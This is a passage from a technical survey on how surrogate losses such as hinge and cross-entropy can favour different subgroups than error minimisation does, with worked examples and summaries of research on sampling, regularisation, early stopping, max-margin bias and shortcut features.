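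A group's pull is its share times the steepness of the loss at its margin. For hinge loss, the pull is the full share when the margin is below 1, zero when it is above 1, and any value from zero to the full share when it is exactly 1. For cross-entropy, the pull is the share times the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. At the minimum of a surrogate risk, changing b or w cannot lower the risk. For b, this means that B's pull equals the pulls of A and C together. For w, it means that B's pull equals K times C's pull, since A's feature is zero and A drops out.

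At K = 1.3, minimising hinge loss gives f(x) = 1 − 2x. A and B both have margin 1, while C has a score of −1.6 and pulls with its full share of 0.25. To balance this, B's pull must be 0.25 × 1.3 = 0.325 and A's must be 0.325 − 0.25 = 0.075. Both are within the groups' shares, so this is the minimum. The classifier misclassifies C and has the lowest possible error rate, 25%.

Cross-entropy on the same data gives f(x) = 2.08 − 1.89x, with scores of 2.08 for A, 0.20 for B and −0.37 for C. The pulls are 0.044, 0.192 and 0.148, which satisfy both conditions. B's score should be negative and C's should be positive, so both groups are misclassified and the error rate is 60%. Hinge loss on A stops falling once A's score reaches 1, but cross-entropy keeps falling, and raising A's score to 2.08 lifts the line above zero at x = 1. As a result, all of B is now misclassified, while A is still classified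 correctly and C is still misclassified. A linear classifier that gets A and B right can come within 0.004 of the minimum cross-entropy, and its error rate is 35 percentage points lower.

At K = 3, both losses again lead to the same labels. Minimising hinge loss gives everyone a score of 1, with pulls of 0.233, 0.35 and 0.117. Minimising cross-entropy gives f(x) = 0.50 + 0.11x, with pulls of 0.151, 0.227 and 0.076. Both classifiers label everyone +1, so they serve C rather than the larger group B, with an error rate of 35%.

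Solving the same conditions for other values of K shows that hinge loss switches when C's share times its distance from A (0.25 × K) exceeds B's share times its distance from A (0.35 × 1).

| Position of C | Fewest errors | Hinge | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K from 1 to about 1.16 | C wrong, 25% | C wrong, 25% | C wrong, 25% |
| About 1.16 to 1.4 | C wrong, 25% | C wrong, 25% | B and C wrong, 60% |
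| 1.4 to about 1.75 | C wrong, 25% | B wrong, 35% | B and C wrong, 60% |
| Above about 1.75 | C wrong, 25% | B wrong, 35% | B wrong, 35% |

With the same model class and data, C's accuracy at K = 1.5 is therefore 100% with hinge loss and 0% with cross-entropy.

Whether a surrogate favours the smaller group depends on which people lie far out. Suppose A and C speak one dialect, making up a 65% majority, and B speaks another. At K = 3, switching from the fewest-errors classifier to either surrogate raises the majority's accuracy from 62% to 100% and lowers the minority's from 100% to zero. If A and B share a dialect instead, the same switch lowers the majority's accuracy from 100% to 53% and raises that of the minority, C, from zero to 100%.

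Minimising errors does not protect small groups either. When a surrogate loss moves the classifier towards a distant minority, some people may therefore prefer the result despite its higher error rate.

### Restricting the labels or restricting the scores

A linear model's predicted labels must split along a hyperplane, and its scores must grow in proportion to the distance from that hyperplane. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) treat these two restrictions separately in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*. Only the second restriction causes problems in the examples above.

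If labels must still split at a single point on the line but scores can take any value with the right sign, the cross-entropy of a correctly classified group can fall to almost zero, because all its members have the same label. A misclassified group's loss is lowest when its score is just on the wrong side of zero, where the loss is about ln 2, or 0.69. The total is then about 0.69 times the error rate, so minimising cross-entropy also minimises errors, and the position of C no longer matters.

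That argument requires every group to be homogeneous. If the features leave some outcomes uncertain, cross-entropy can choose differently even with free scores. Suppose 20% of people have x = 1 and always have the label +1, while 80% have x = 2 and have the label +1 only 35% of the time. A regulation requires any rule that labels x = 1 as +1 to do the same for x = 2. Labelling everyone −1 is wrong for 48% of people, and labelling everyone +1 is wrong for 52%. Minimising hinge loss leads to −1 for everyone, the more accurate of the two, but minimising cross-entropy leads to +1 for everyone. Switching from hinge loss to cross-entropy therefore lowers the larger group's accuracy from 65% to 35% and raises the smaller group's from zero to 100%.

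This happens because each loss penalizes a wrong sign differently. A wrong sign adds 1 error per person in the certain group and 0.3 in the uncertain one. It adds 0.69 and 0.046 to the cross-entropy, a ratio of 15 to 1 instead of about 3 to 1. Cross-entropy therefore gives less weight to people whose outcomes are hard to predict. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that with free scores, hinge loss always ranks the permitted classifiers in the same order as the error rate does. No other commonly used loss has this property.

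Minimising hinge loss is no longer guaranteed to give the best permitted classifier once the scores must also be linear. Kitagawa and colleagues show this with three points whose better labels are +, −, +, as in the three-group example, and a rule that the predicted label can change from − to + as x increases, but not from + to −. If the scores are otherwise unrestricted, minimising hinge loss gives the best permitted classifier, but minimising exponential loss does not. If the scores must be linear and non-decreasing, minimising hinge loss also fails to give the best permitted classifier.

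Kitagawa and colleagues also give conditions under which minimizing hinge loss still yields the best permitted classifier. The main condition is that, for every permitted way of labelling people, the model class contains the step function that equals +1 for people given one label and −1 for people given the other. The class of all non-decreasing functions with values between −1 and 1 meets the conditions for the monotone rule, but the class of linear functions does not, because it contains no such step functions.

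Even then, the guarantee holds only at the exact minimum. Suppose half the population has x = 1 and the label +1, the other half has x = 2 and the label −1, and scores cannot decrease as x increases. Any constant score between −1 and 1 achieves the minimum hinge risk of 1 and classifies one group correctly. Scores of −0.01 for the first group and 0.01 for the second have a hinge risk of 1.01, but misclassify both groups.

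### Less artificial data

The published construction closest to the three-group example comes from Ben-David and colleagues, who use it to prove that no convex loss can do much better than hinge. In one version, 95% of cases are at x = 1/9 with the label +1, 4% are at −1/9 with the label −1, and 1% are at −1 with the label +1. The score 9x gets only the distant 1% wrong, but each of those cases has a hinge loss of 10, for a risk of 0.10. A constant score of 1 gets the 4% wrong at a loss of 2 each, for a risk of 0.08. Minimising hinge loss therefore misclassifies the 4% to get the 1% right. Multiplying each group's share by its distance from the large cluster again predicts which group is classified correctly, since 1% × 10/9 is more than 4% × 2/9.

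People rarely fall into three neat clusters, but Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) proved in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* that the effect also occurs on smoother data. Their features follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the labels follow a linear rule except for some points far from the origin, which have the opposite label. They treat these opposite labels as noise, but the mathematics is the same if the labels are correct and the distant points belong to a group with a different pattern. If the best linear boundary has error rate OPT, the minimiser of any convex loss has an error rate of at least a constant times OPT·√ln(1/OPT).

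The penalty grows as the tails become heavier, which fits the role of distance. With OPT at 0.1% and constants ignored, the extra factor is about 2.6 for Gaussian features, about 7 for log-concave features, whose tails can be as heavy as exponential, and 10 for a distribution whose two-dimensional density falls off as the fifth power of distance. Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude that the weakness is inherent in convex losses and not the product of pathological cases. The same noise defeats every convex loss.

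*Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) gives a worse case for cross-entropy. All the data lie within a bounded region, mostly in a uniform disc. Two small squares with a total share of OPT carry labels that contradict the best boundary, and some extra correctly labelled data lie in strips along it. The squares and strips together tilt the cross-entropy minimiser by an angle of order √OPT, so its error rate is also of order √OPT. When OPT is small, the tilt is too slight to classify the squares correctly, so it only adds errors in the disc.

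The proved lower bound is √OPT/(60π), which exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.003%. It establishes how the error grows but gives little indication of its size in practice. The construction also depends on abrupt jumps in the data density. Ji and colleagues show that if the density varies smoothly with direction, the error rate is roughly OPT, up to a logarithmic factor. A second round of training with a hinge-type loss, started from the logistic solution, achieves the same error rate without the smoothness condition.

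Surrogates work well under some conditions. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) considers data whose feature vectors all have length 1. If a linear boundary separates the true classes with a modest gap, and each class is log-concave and spread almost evenly in all directions, minimising the surrogate gives almost no errors on the correctly labelled data, even when an adversary has mislabelled a constant fraction of the examples. Equal lengths rule out the leverage that drives the examples above. If every x in the one-weight example had magnitude 1, A would always win. The practical risk should therefore be greatest for features with long tails, such as incomes or counts, and for groups concentrated in those tails.

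The choice of loss can affect groups even when it leaves the predicted labels unchanged. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a population in which group membership predicts the label slightly better than the only other feature does, for example with 90% accuracy against 80%. Minimising hinge loss gives scores that depend on group membership alone, so everyone in one group is labelled +1 and everyone in the other −1. Minimising cross-entropy gives the same labels, but its scores still reflect the other feature. If someone later corrects the classifier to give both groups equal true and false positive rates, the cross-entropy scores contain enough information to do this well. The best possible correction based on the hinge scores is no better than a coin toss, although the other feature alone would meet the requirement with 80% accuracy.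 The sharp scores that make hinge loss safer in other settings are a disadvantage here.

### Do flexible models make such cases rare?

One objection is that modern models are far more flexible than a straight line, and the examples support it. Adding an intercept resolves the first example, adding a cubic term resolves its symmetric version, and a quadratic score such as x² − 2.5x + 1 classifies all three groups correctly at K = 3. Chen and colleagues expect a similar benefit on real data. If the outcome follows a more complicated pattern in the region where one group is concentrated, a model with more capacity may reduce that group's disadvantage, provided the extra variance does not cancel the gain.

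Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, tested how the effect of the loss depends on model size. They measured the cost of mistakes, not accuracy by subgroup. In the German Credit dataset, one kind of mistake costs five times as much as the other. Over 100 runs with samples of 500, linear models had an average cost of 0.796 when trained with cross-entropy, 0.685 when the decision threshold was tuned afterwards, and 0.625 when trained with a weighted hinge loss instead. With a four-layer neural network the gap closed, though the hinge-type losses were still the best or close to it.

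Their theory explains why tuning the threshold was not enough. They construct data for which the best boundary is a straight line at any ratio of costs, but the slope of the line depends on the ratio. A linear model trained with cross-entropy has a single slope, and moving the threshold shifts the line without changing that slope. So training with cross-entropy can miss the ideal boundary even when the model class contains it, because cross-entropy requires fitting the probabilities everywhere and the class may be too small for that.

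The objection is weaker where people restrict models on purpose. Kitagawa and colleagues point to lenders who need monotone rules and to doctors and courts that want rules they can explain. Finocchiaro and colleagues add small devices, as well as systems that must respond very quickly, such as advertising auctions. In these settings, such requirements determine the model class rather than fit to the data, so there is little reason to expect it to contain the best classifier.

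For linear models, the gap between surrogates and exact error minimisation appears on real data. He and Little (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, computed the linear classifier with the fewest training mistakes on small datasets from a standard public collection. On most of them, this classifier also had higher test accuracy than the usual approximate methods. They did not report which groups gained or lost. The difference in overall accuracy means some predictions changed, but the changes could be spread evenly over the population.

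Even a flexible network can bend its boundary around a small cluster only if its features distinguish that cluster from its neighbours and the training data has enough examples to locate it. In the three-group example at K = 1.3, a quadratic score must change sign twice, the second time in the narrow gap between 1 and 1.3. A nominally flexible model is most likely to behave like a rigid one on groups that are small and close to others with different labels.

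## How does a small sample interact with the mismatch?

A classifier trained on a small sample can serve the wrong group by chance, and more data makes this less likely. But if the surrogate and the error rate favour different groups in the full population, more data only makes the classifier more likely to serve the group the surrogate favours. Even if both favour the same group, training with the surrogate may need far more examples to find that group than minimising errors directly would.

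### Estimation error and mismatch

If training could use the whole population instead of a sample, the error rate would change by an amount called the estimation error. The mismatch is whatever gap would remain:

error rate of the trained classifier − lowest error rate in the model class = estimation error + mismatch

In the earlier example with two groups and one weight, no classifier serves both group A (70% of people, x = 1) and group B (30%, x = m). Minimising hinge loss or cross-entropy serves B when B's share times m exceeds A's share. In a sample, the same rule applies with each group's number of examples in place of its share, while minimising the zero-one loss serves whichever group has more examples.

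When m = 2, both approaches serve A in the full population and the mismatch is zero. A random sample of 50 contains 35 members of A on average. Training with the surrogate serves B if the sample contains 33 or fewer members of A, which happens with probability 0.32. Minimising errors serves B only if the sample contains 24 or fewer, which happens with probability 0.0009.

| Examples | Fewest errors serves B | Surrogate serves B, m = 2 | Surrogate serves B, m = 3 |
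|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 250 | below 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | below 0.001 | 0.01 | above 0.999 |

At m = 2, the surrogate switches to B when A's share of the sample falls below two thirds, only 3.3 percentage points under its true share. The zero-one loss switches when A's share falls below one half, 20 points under its true share. Random variation in a share shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the surrogate needs about (20/3.3)², or 36, times as many examples to be equally reliable. Reducing the chance of serving B to 1% takes roughly 1,000 examples with the surrogate and about 30 with the zero-one loss.

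At m = 3, minimizing the surrogate on the full population gives a classifier that serves B and has a 70% error rate, compared with 30% if it served A. With a sample of 50 examples, the classifier serves A 22% of the time by chance, which lowers its average error rate to 61%. Collecting more data therefore makes the classifier worse on average, and the estimation error is −9 percentage points.

At the switching point, m = 7/3, the best weight for cross-entropy is exactly zero. Larger samples bring the trained weight closer to zero, but its sign, which decides everyone's label, is about equally likely to be positive or negative however large the sample.

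### Strong regularisation

A common response to a small sample is regularisation, which limits the size of the weights to keep the model from fitting noise in the data. The usual version adds a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the average loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and a larger λ limits the weights more.

When λ is large, all scores are small, and the surrogate matters only near margin 0. A smooth loss is almost a straight line there. At a margin of 0.1, for example, cross-entropy is 0.6444, and the straight line that touches it at zero gives 0.6431. With a straight line in place of the loss, the best weights are

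w = (−φ′(0)/λ) × average of (label × features)

The slope φ′(0) differs between hinge loss and cross-entropy, but it affects only the length of w, not its direction, so the choice of surrogate no longer affects the labels. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) proves this in the limit for every twice-differentiable convex potential (a convex, decreasing margin loss). For hinge loss, the result is exact once λ is at least R², where R is the length of the longest feature vector, because the scores then never exceed 1 and no case reaches the flat part of the hinge.

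The straight-line loss, 1 − margin, is called "unhinged" because it is hinge loss without the floor at zero. If some linear classifier gets every case right, scaling up its weights lowers the unhinged loss indefinitely, so the loss has a minimum only if the weights are limited. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) makes this point and equates the resulting weight vector with that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which compares a case with the average member of each class.

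This average can be bad for a small group. With a linear loss, unlike ordinary hinge loss or cross-entropy, every case keeps influencing the weights equally strongly however well the model already classifies it, so the majority's influence never shrinks relative to that of the cases the model still gets wrong.

Suppose that for 95% of people, the first feature equals the label and the second is zero. For the other 5%, the first feature is the opposite of the label and the second is twice the label. A linear model with weights (1, 1) classifies everyone correctly, with a margin of 1. But strong regularisation pushes the weights towards the direction of the average of label times features, which is (0.90, 0.10). Weights in that direction give the minority a margin proportional to −0.90 + 2 × 0.10 = −0.70, so the model misclassifies all of them. With hinge loss, the model classifies the minority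 correctly when the regularisation strength λ is below 0.2 and incorrectly when it is above 0.2. Under strong regularisation, the minority would have to exceed one sixth of the population to be classified correctly.

This can happen without sampling error, but small samples make it more likely. People usually choose λ by testing several values on held-out data, and scarce data tends to favour a large one. A sample of 50 from this population contains two or three members of the minority on average, and 8% of such samples contain none. Overall accuracy is still 95% when the classifier gets the whole minority wrong. Chen and colleagues caution that regularisation may not preserve fairness, since it can increase the bias of one group's predictions.

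Regularisation doesn't always hurt small groups. In the example with one weight it changes nothing, because the penalty is flat at w = 0 and the sign of the weight depends only on the slope there. In the three-group example, with labels +, −, + along a line and C at K = 1.3, the average of label times features is 0.30 for the constant and −0.025 for x. Strong regularisation therefore gives everyone the label +1, which misclassifies only B, for an error rate of 35%. Without regularisation, hinge loss gets only C wrong (25%) and cross-entropy gets both B and C wrong (60%). Strong regularisation makes hinge loss less accurate and cross-entropy more accurate, and under both it raises the accuracy of C, the smallest group, from zero to 100%.

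### Stopping before the minority catches up

Stopping training early has a similar effect. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, its first step points along the same average of label times features. In the 95-to-5 example, cross-entropy training with a step size of 1 classifies the majority correctly after one step, but needs about 20 more to classify the minority correctly.

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyse this delay for general models. They split the training loss into a majority part and a minority part, and compare the model trained on everyone with one trained on the majority alone, which they call the stereotypical predictor. Let τ be an upper bound on the slope and curvature of the minority part, and δ a lower bound on the curvature of the majority part wherever that part is nearly flat. If τ is small enough, each minimum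 of the full loss is paired with exactly one minimum of the majority loss, and the weights at the two minima are at most 4τ/δ apart.

For linear regression, the key ratio is the minority's number of examples times its largest feature variance, divided by the majority's number of examples times its smallest feature variance. These variances are measured around zero, so a group far from the origin has a large one. Doubling the dataset without changing its composition doesn't change the ratio, so having little data overall doesn't explain why the fitted model is close to the majority-only model.

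The theorem covers minorities with ordinary feature values. In the two-group example at m = 3, the ratio for squared loss is (0.3 × 9)/(0.7 × 1), or about 3.9. This is far too large for the theorem to apply, and the classifier serves the small group better.

Two models can have nearly the same weights and still treat the minority very differently. Bachoc and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two-class image data with a minority of about 3%, first on the majority alone and then on everyone. Over 30 runs, the second phase moved the weights by only 0.6% of their length, but took 469 epochs (passes through the data) on average. In another comparison, overall training accuracy passed 99% after 100 epochs from a random start, but stopping there left the minority with a much higher loss. The minority's own accuracy took 140 epochs to pass 99%, and 600 from a deliberately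 unlucky start.

They also trained a network on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. Their minority was high-income women, who made up 3% of the training data. After overall training accuracy reached 90%, the minority needed more than four times as many additional epochs to reach the same level. On CIFAR-10 with one class cut to 1% of its usual size, the extra time ranged from 145% for the largest network to 450% for the smallest. Because the minority in that experiment is a whole class, the result shows slow learning of rare labels and may not carry over to subgroups that contain both labels.

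The theory in this work concerns smooth surrogates, and the Adult network minimised cross-entropy, while the accuracies count zero-one mistakes. The experiments don't compare one surrogate with another. They do show that a group gap in a briefly trained network may come from stopping too soon, so two losses that learn at different speeds can produce different gaps even if their minimisers agree. (What happens once a network fits every training example is a separate question.)

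### Sampling error moves risk between groups

Sampling error raises overall risk on average, but it need not raise every group's. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, work this out for linear regression with two groups that must share one model. The target is the model that minimises a chosen weighted average of the two groups' squared losses. Replacing it with a model estimated from data changes each group's risk by the sum of two terms:

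- a term that is never negative and shrinks in proportion to 1/n
- a signed term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and cancels in the weighted average

The shared model is a compromise between the groups, so a small move away from it usually brings it closer to one group's own best model and further from the other's. Sampling error can therefore lower one group's loss while raising the other's. With 100 times as much data, the extra overall loss from sampling error falls by a factor of about 100, but the loss shifted between groups falls only by a factor of about 10. In a large sample, overall risk may therefore look stable while its division between the groups is still changing.

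Fallah and colleagues prove that a model trained on a large enough sample has a probability close to one half of serving a given group better than the target model does. This result assumes that the groups have different best models and that the designer knows how each group's features vary. The two groups can't both gain from the same sample, because the target model already minimises the weighted risk.

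In simulations with 15 features, the spread of a group's features affected its increase in risk more than its number of examples did. With 30 examples from each group, the group whose features were 2.5 times as spread out had the larger increase. When the spread was equal but one group had 50 examples and the other had 30, the increases were about the same.

All the losses here are smooth and could serve as surrogates in classification. The main results use squared loss. An appendix to the October 2026 version extends the analysis to logistic regression with cross-entropy, where the same signed term appears. The work doesn't measure classification errors, which can change abruptly even when cross-entropy barely changes, as in the one-weight example.

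### Bias and variance in each group

Chen and colleagues decompose the zero-one loss into bias and variance. For each case, they define the main prediction as the label that most training samples would lead the classifier to predict. Bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the best possible label and 0 otherwise. Variance is the probability that a random training sample leads to a label other than the main prediction. Variance raises the error rate where the main prediction is right and lowers it where the main prediction is wrong.

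In the one-weight example with 50 examples and surrogate training, the decomposition's noise term is zero because x determines the label.

| Group | Bias | Contribution of variance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, m = 2 | 0 | +32 points | 32% |
| B, m = 2 | 100 points | −32 points | 68% |
| A, m = 3 | 100 points | −22 points | 78% |
| B, m = 3 | 0 | +22 points | 22% |

Removing the variance with more data helps one group and hurts the other. At m = 2, group B has 100 points of bias that come from the model class, because the classifier with the fewest errors also gets B wrong. Group A has the same amount of bias at m = 3, but it comes from the surrogate.

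Chen and colleagues model each group's error rate as α·n^(−β) + δ, a curve that falls towards a floor δ as the sample size n grows. The floor includes error from mismatch, noise and the limits of the model class. Because the curve only falls, it can't describe group A at m = 3, whose error rate rises from 78% to 100% as n grows.

On the Adult data, researchers trained random forests (collections of decision trees) on samples of increasing size and averaged the results over 50 trials. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 examples reduced the gap between men and women in false negatives, the share of high earners whom the model misses, by 40%. From fitted curves, they estimated that this gap would be about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. The false-positive gap would be about 8 points, practically the same as they measured on the full dataset. Much of the false-negative gap was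 therefore estimation error, but it seems that more data would remove almost none of the false-positive gap.

They also used logistic regression to predict deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Some differences between ethnic groups shrank with more data, but each group's error appeared to level off. White patients were the largest group, at 71%, but did not have the lowest error. Dwork and colleagues propose training a separate classifier for each group to address conflicts within a model class. In preliminary tests on these problems, this raised error rates in both groups because each classifier had less data to learn from.

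A gap that remains with unlimited data may have a cause other than the surrogate. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, give an example in which everyone's outcome equals a single feature, but the model is given that feature with random measurement error. Two thirds of people belong to a group that averages 1, and the rest to a group that averages 4. Even with infinite data, linear regression gives a slope of 8/11 instead of 1, because measurement error flattens the fitted line. The line underestimates the smaller group's outcomes by 0.55 on average and overestimates the larger group's by 0.27, although the measurement error has the same distribution for everyone. The example uses regression with squared loss, but a classifier's learning curve could level off for the same reason.

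### Variance across training samples

One trained model is not enough to tell how much its group accuracies depend on chance. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this by resampling. They drew 101 new training sets from the original by sampling with replacement, trained a model on each, and repeated this for 10 train/test splits. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two such models give the same person the same label. It ranges from about 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1.

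On COMPAS, a widely used dataset on reoffending, about half the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7 with random forests, and nearly a quarter had a label that was close to random. The pattern was almost identical across racial groups. On the Adult data, predictions were less consistent for men than for women. In the one-weight example at m = 2, two models trained on separate samples of 50 agree with probability 0.57, so everyone's label is nearly arbitrary.

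This variation can look like a group gap. Logistic regression on COMPAS had an average gap in false positive rates of 2.1 percentage points between racial groups, with a standard deviation of 1.8. When Cooper and colleagues looked at many models instead of one, they found similarly small gaps on most datasets, including mortgage records with 244,107 and 576,978 examples, though Adult was one of the exceptions. They argue that many larger gaps in the literature come from testing only a handful of models.

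They measure error with zero-one loss and a version that weights false positives and false negatives differently. Their formal set-up also describes training as minimising such a loss, but the logistic regressions and support vector machines in their experiments minimise surrogates. Like Chen and colleagues, they did not set out to compare surrogates, so their results can't separate mismatch from other lasting causes of a gap. The results are still relevant to such a comparison, because if retraining with the same loss moves a group's accuracy by two points, a two-point difference between hinge loss and cross-entropy in one run is little evidence that the choice of loss matters.

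Cooper and colleagues reduce the variation by letting the 101 models vote and declining to predict when too few agree. On Adult, this lowered the gap in false negatives from 6.3 to 4.1 points, but it also meant declining more often for men. Voting cannot remove mismatch, however. As Cooper and colleagues note, a training process can be perfectly self-consistent and still wrong. In the example at m = 3, a single model trained on 50 examples serves A 22% of the time, but a vote among 101 models trained on independent samples would almost never do so.

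Voting among resamples also cannot correct for an unrepresentative original sample. Suppose that m = 2 and the one available sample has 33 members of A instead of the expected 35. Minimizing the surrogate loss on this sample mistakenly produces a classifier that serves B. The same happens with about 55% of its resamples, so the vote will usually repeat the mistake.

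## What happens once a model fits its training data perfectly?

A model with enough features can usually classify every training example correctly, whatever its group. All classifiers that do so have the same zero-one loss on the training data, even if they treat new members of a group very differently. Which of them training produces depends on the surrogate loss and the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters. Gradient descent on cross-entropy slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, and giving a small group more weight in training does little to change that end point.

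### Why cross-entropy leads to the max-margin classifier

Data are linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every example right. Among the classifiers that do, the max-margin classifier has the largest value of the smallest margin divided by the length of the weight vector. Equivalently, it has the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on cross-entropy converges in direction to this classifier on any separable dataset, from any starting point, if the learning rate is small enough. The proof has four steps.

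1. Scaling up a set of separating weights raises every margin and lowers the loss. No finite weights minimise it, so the weights grow without limit, and so does every margin.
2. At a large margin, the slope of cross-entropy is almost exactly e^(−margin). An example at margin 5 therefore affects the gradient about 150 times as much as one at margin 10. Once both margins have doubled, the ratio is about 22,000.
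3. The gradient soon consists almost entirely of the examples with the smallest margins, which are called support vectors.
4. Because the weights keep growing, the early steps matter less and less. The direction of the weights becomes a positive combination of support vectors, and this is the condition that identifies the max-margin classifier.

The direction of the weights converges very slowly. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but on almost all datasets the error in direction is of order 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about 1,000 but only halves the error in direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the weight vector late in training as growing while it slowly rotates.

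Gradient descent on hinge loss stops as soon as every margin reaches 1, so where it stops depends on the path it took. With a small enough penalty on the weights, however, the hinge minimiser is exactly the max-margin classifier. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) explains that logistic regression also approaches this classifier as the penalty shrinks to zero. The two losses can therefore produce the same classifier on separable data, even if their minimisers would differ in the full population.

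### Group weights lose their effect

A common way to protect a small group is reweighting, which multiplies the loss on its examples by a constant c. At large margins the weighted loss is c·e^(−margin), which equals e^(−(margin − ln c)). A weight of 19 therefore has the same effect as lowering the group's margins by ln 19, or 2.94. This fixed shift is large when margins are near 1, but it becomes small relative to the margins as they keep growing.

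In the earlier example with a 95% majority and a 5% minority, the max-margin classifier has weights (1, 1). With a step size of 1, a million steps of cross-entropy training bring the majority's margin to about 13.4 and the minority's to 11.5. If both groups have equal total weight in the loss, the margins are 12.7 and 13.8, so the minority's is now larger. In both runs, though, the classifier's weights are approaching the direction (1, 1).

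Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights on the loss affected deep networks early in training, but the effect faded over later epochs as long as the network could separate the training data. A penalty on the squared weights of the network (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that dropout did not restore the effect, but found that L2 regularisation helped only when the training classes were balanced.

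Reweighting still works when the model can't separate the data. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that, for linear models, the weights change the solution when the data are not separable, but affect only the speed of convergence when they are. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) relies on this by refitting only a trained network's last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every example. Stopping early can also preserve the benefit. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) points out that the max-margin tendency appears only very late in training, and that reweighting can speed up learning in the early epochs.

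### How shortcuts enter a classifier

Many studies of perfect fit involve a shortcut, a feature that agrees with the label in most training examples but not reliably elsewhere. The background in photographs of cows and camels is one such feature. The examples where the shortcut disagrees with the label form a minority group that contains both labels.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers use shortcuts even when a stable feature, such as an animal's shape, determines the label. They identified two causes, which they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

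Statistical skew comes from slow convergence. Suppose the stable feature always equals the label, while the shortcut equals it 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The max-margin classifier gives the shortcut zero weight. But if gradient descent on exponential loss starts from zero and takes very small steps, the shortcut's weight quickly rises to ½·ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.10, and stays there, while the stable feature's weight grows only logarithmically with training time. The shortcut's weight is 17% of the stable feature's at time 1,000 and still 8% at time 1,000,000.

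The classifier labels all four combinations of the two features correctly throughout. It misclassifies only new cases in which the shortcut is much stronger than in training, more than 12 times stronger at time 1,000,000. Reweighting does help in this example, because giving the two groups equal total weight keeps the shortcut's weight at zero from the start. Reweighting corrects a bias that comes from stopping early, but it can't correct one in the max-margin classifier itself.

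Nagarajan and colleagues isolated statistical skew in neural networks by copying the majority's images until they outnumbered the minority's by 10 to 1. Copying images doesn't change the max-margin classifier, but these networks relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on balanced data, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

Geometric skew affects the max-margin classifier directly. On those two image collections, a linear classifier needs longer weights to separate a larger number of examples by a margin of 1. It can therefore be cheaper, in weight length, to let the shortcut handle the majority and use the stable features only for the minority. Let r be the length of weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the length needed for everyone, using only stable features in both cases. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w in the max-margin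 classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

With r = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the shortcut lowers a margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to turn a margin of 1 into a mistake. When r is ¼ or more, the lower bound gives no information.

The same reasoning applies to some groups that have no association with the label. In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. When they tinted all the test photographs green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

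### A shortcut that beats a perfect feature

The shortcut can do more damage when the data also contain noise. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift!*, built a linear example with three kinds of features:

- a stable feature, which always equals the label
- a shortcut, which is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label 90% of the time
- 298 noise features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution

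The stable feature alone classifies every case correctly. Puli and colleagues used cross-entropy to train a linear model with 300 weights, fewer than its 1,000 training examples, and it reached 100% training accuracy. On new cases, its accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut held but only about 30% where it failed. The shortcut failed in 90% of the test data, so overall accuracy was below 40%. It was still below 50% after 50,000 epochs, when the training loss was around one billionth.

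The model could reach perfect training accuracy by using the noise features. Puli and colleagues call the training examples in which the shortcut fails the leftover group. For these examples, the model used combinations of noise features that happened to offset the shortcut, but those combinations don't help on new cases. Because the noise is Gaussian, the two test accuracies also indicate how much the model used each feature. If they are exactly 90% and 30%, the shortcut moves the score about 2.4 times as much as the stable feature does.

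This gap comes from limited data, one of the four sources of a group gap. A classifier that minimised either surrogate over the whole population would classify everyone correctly. But many classifiers fit a sample of 1,000 perfectly, and training produces one that does badly on the leftover group.

Puli and colleagues attribute the result to the max-margin tendency and prove a theorem about it. Let n be the number of examples, k the number in the leftover group, d the number of features and B the size of the shortcut. For some constants C1, C2 and N0, suppose that

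- n > N0 and k < n/10
- d ≥ C1·k·ln(3n)
- B > C2·√(d/k)

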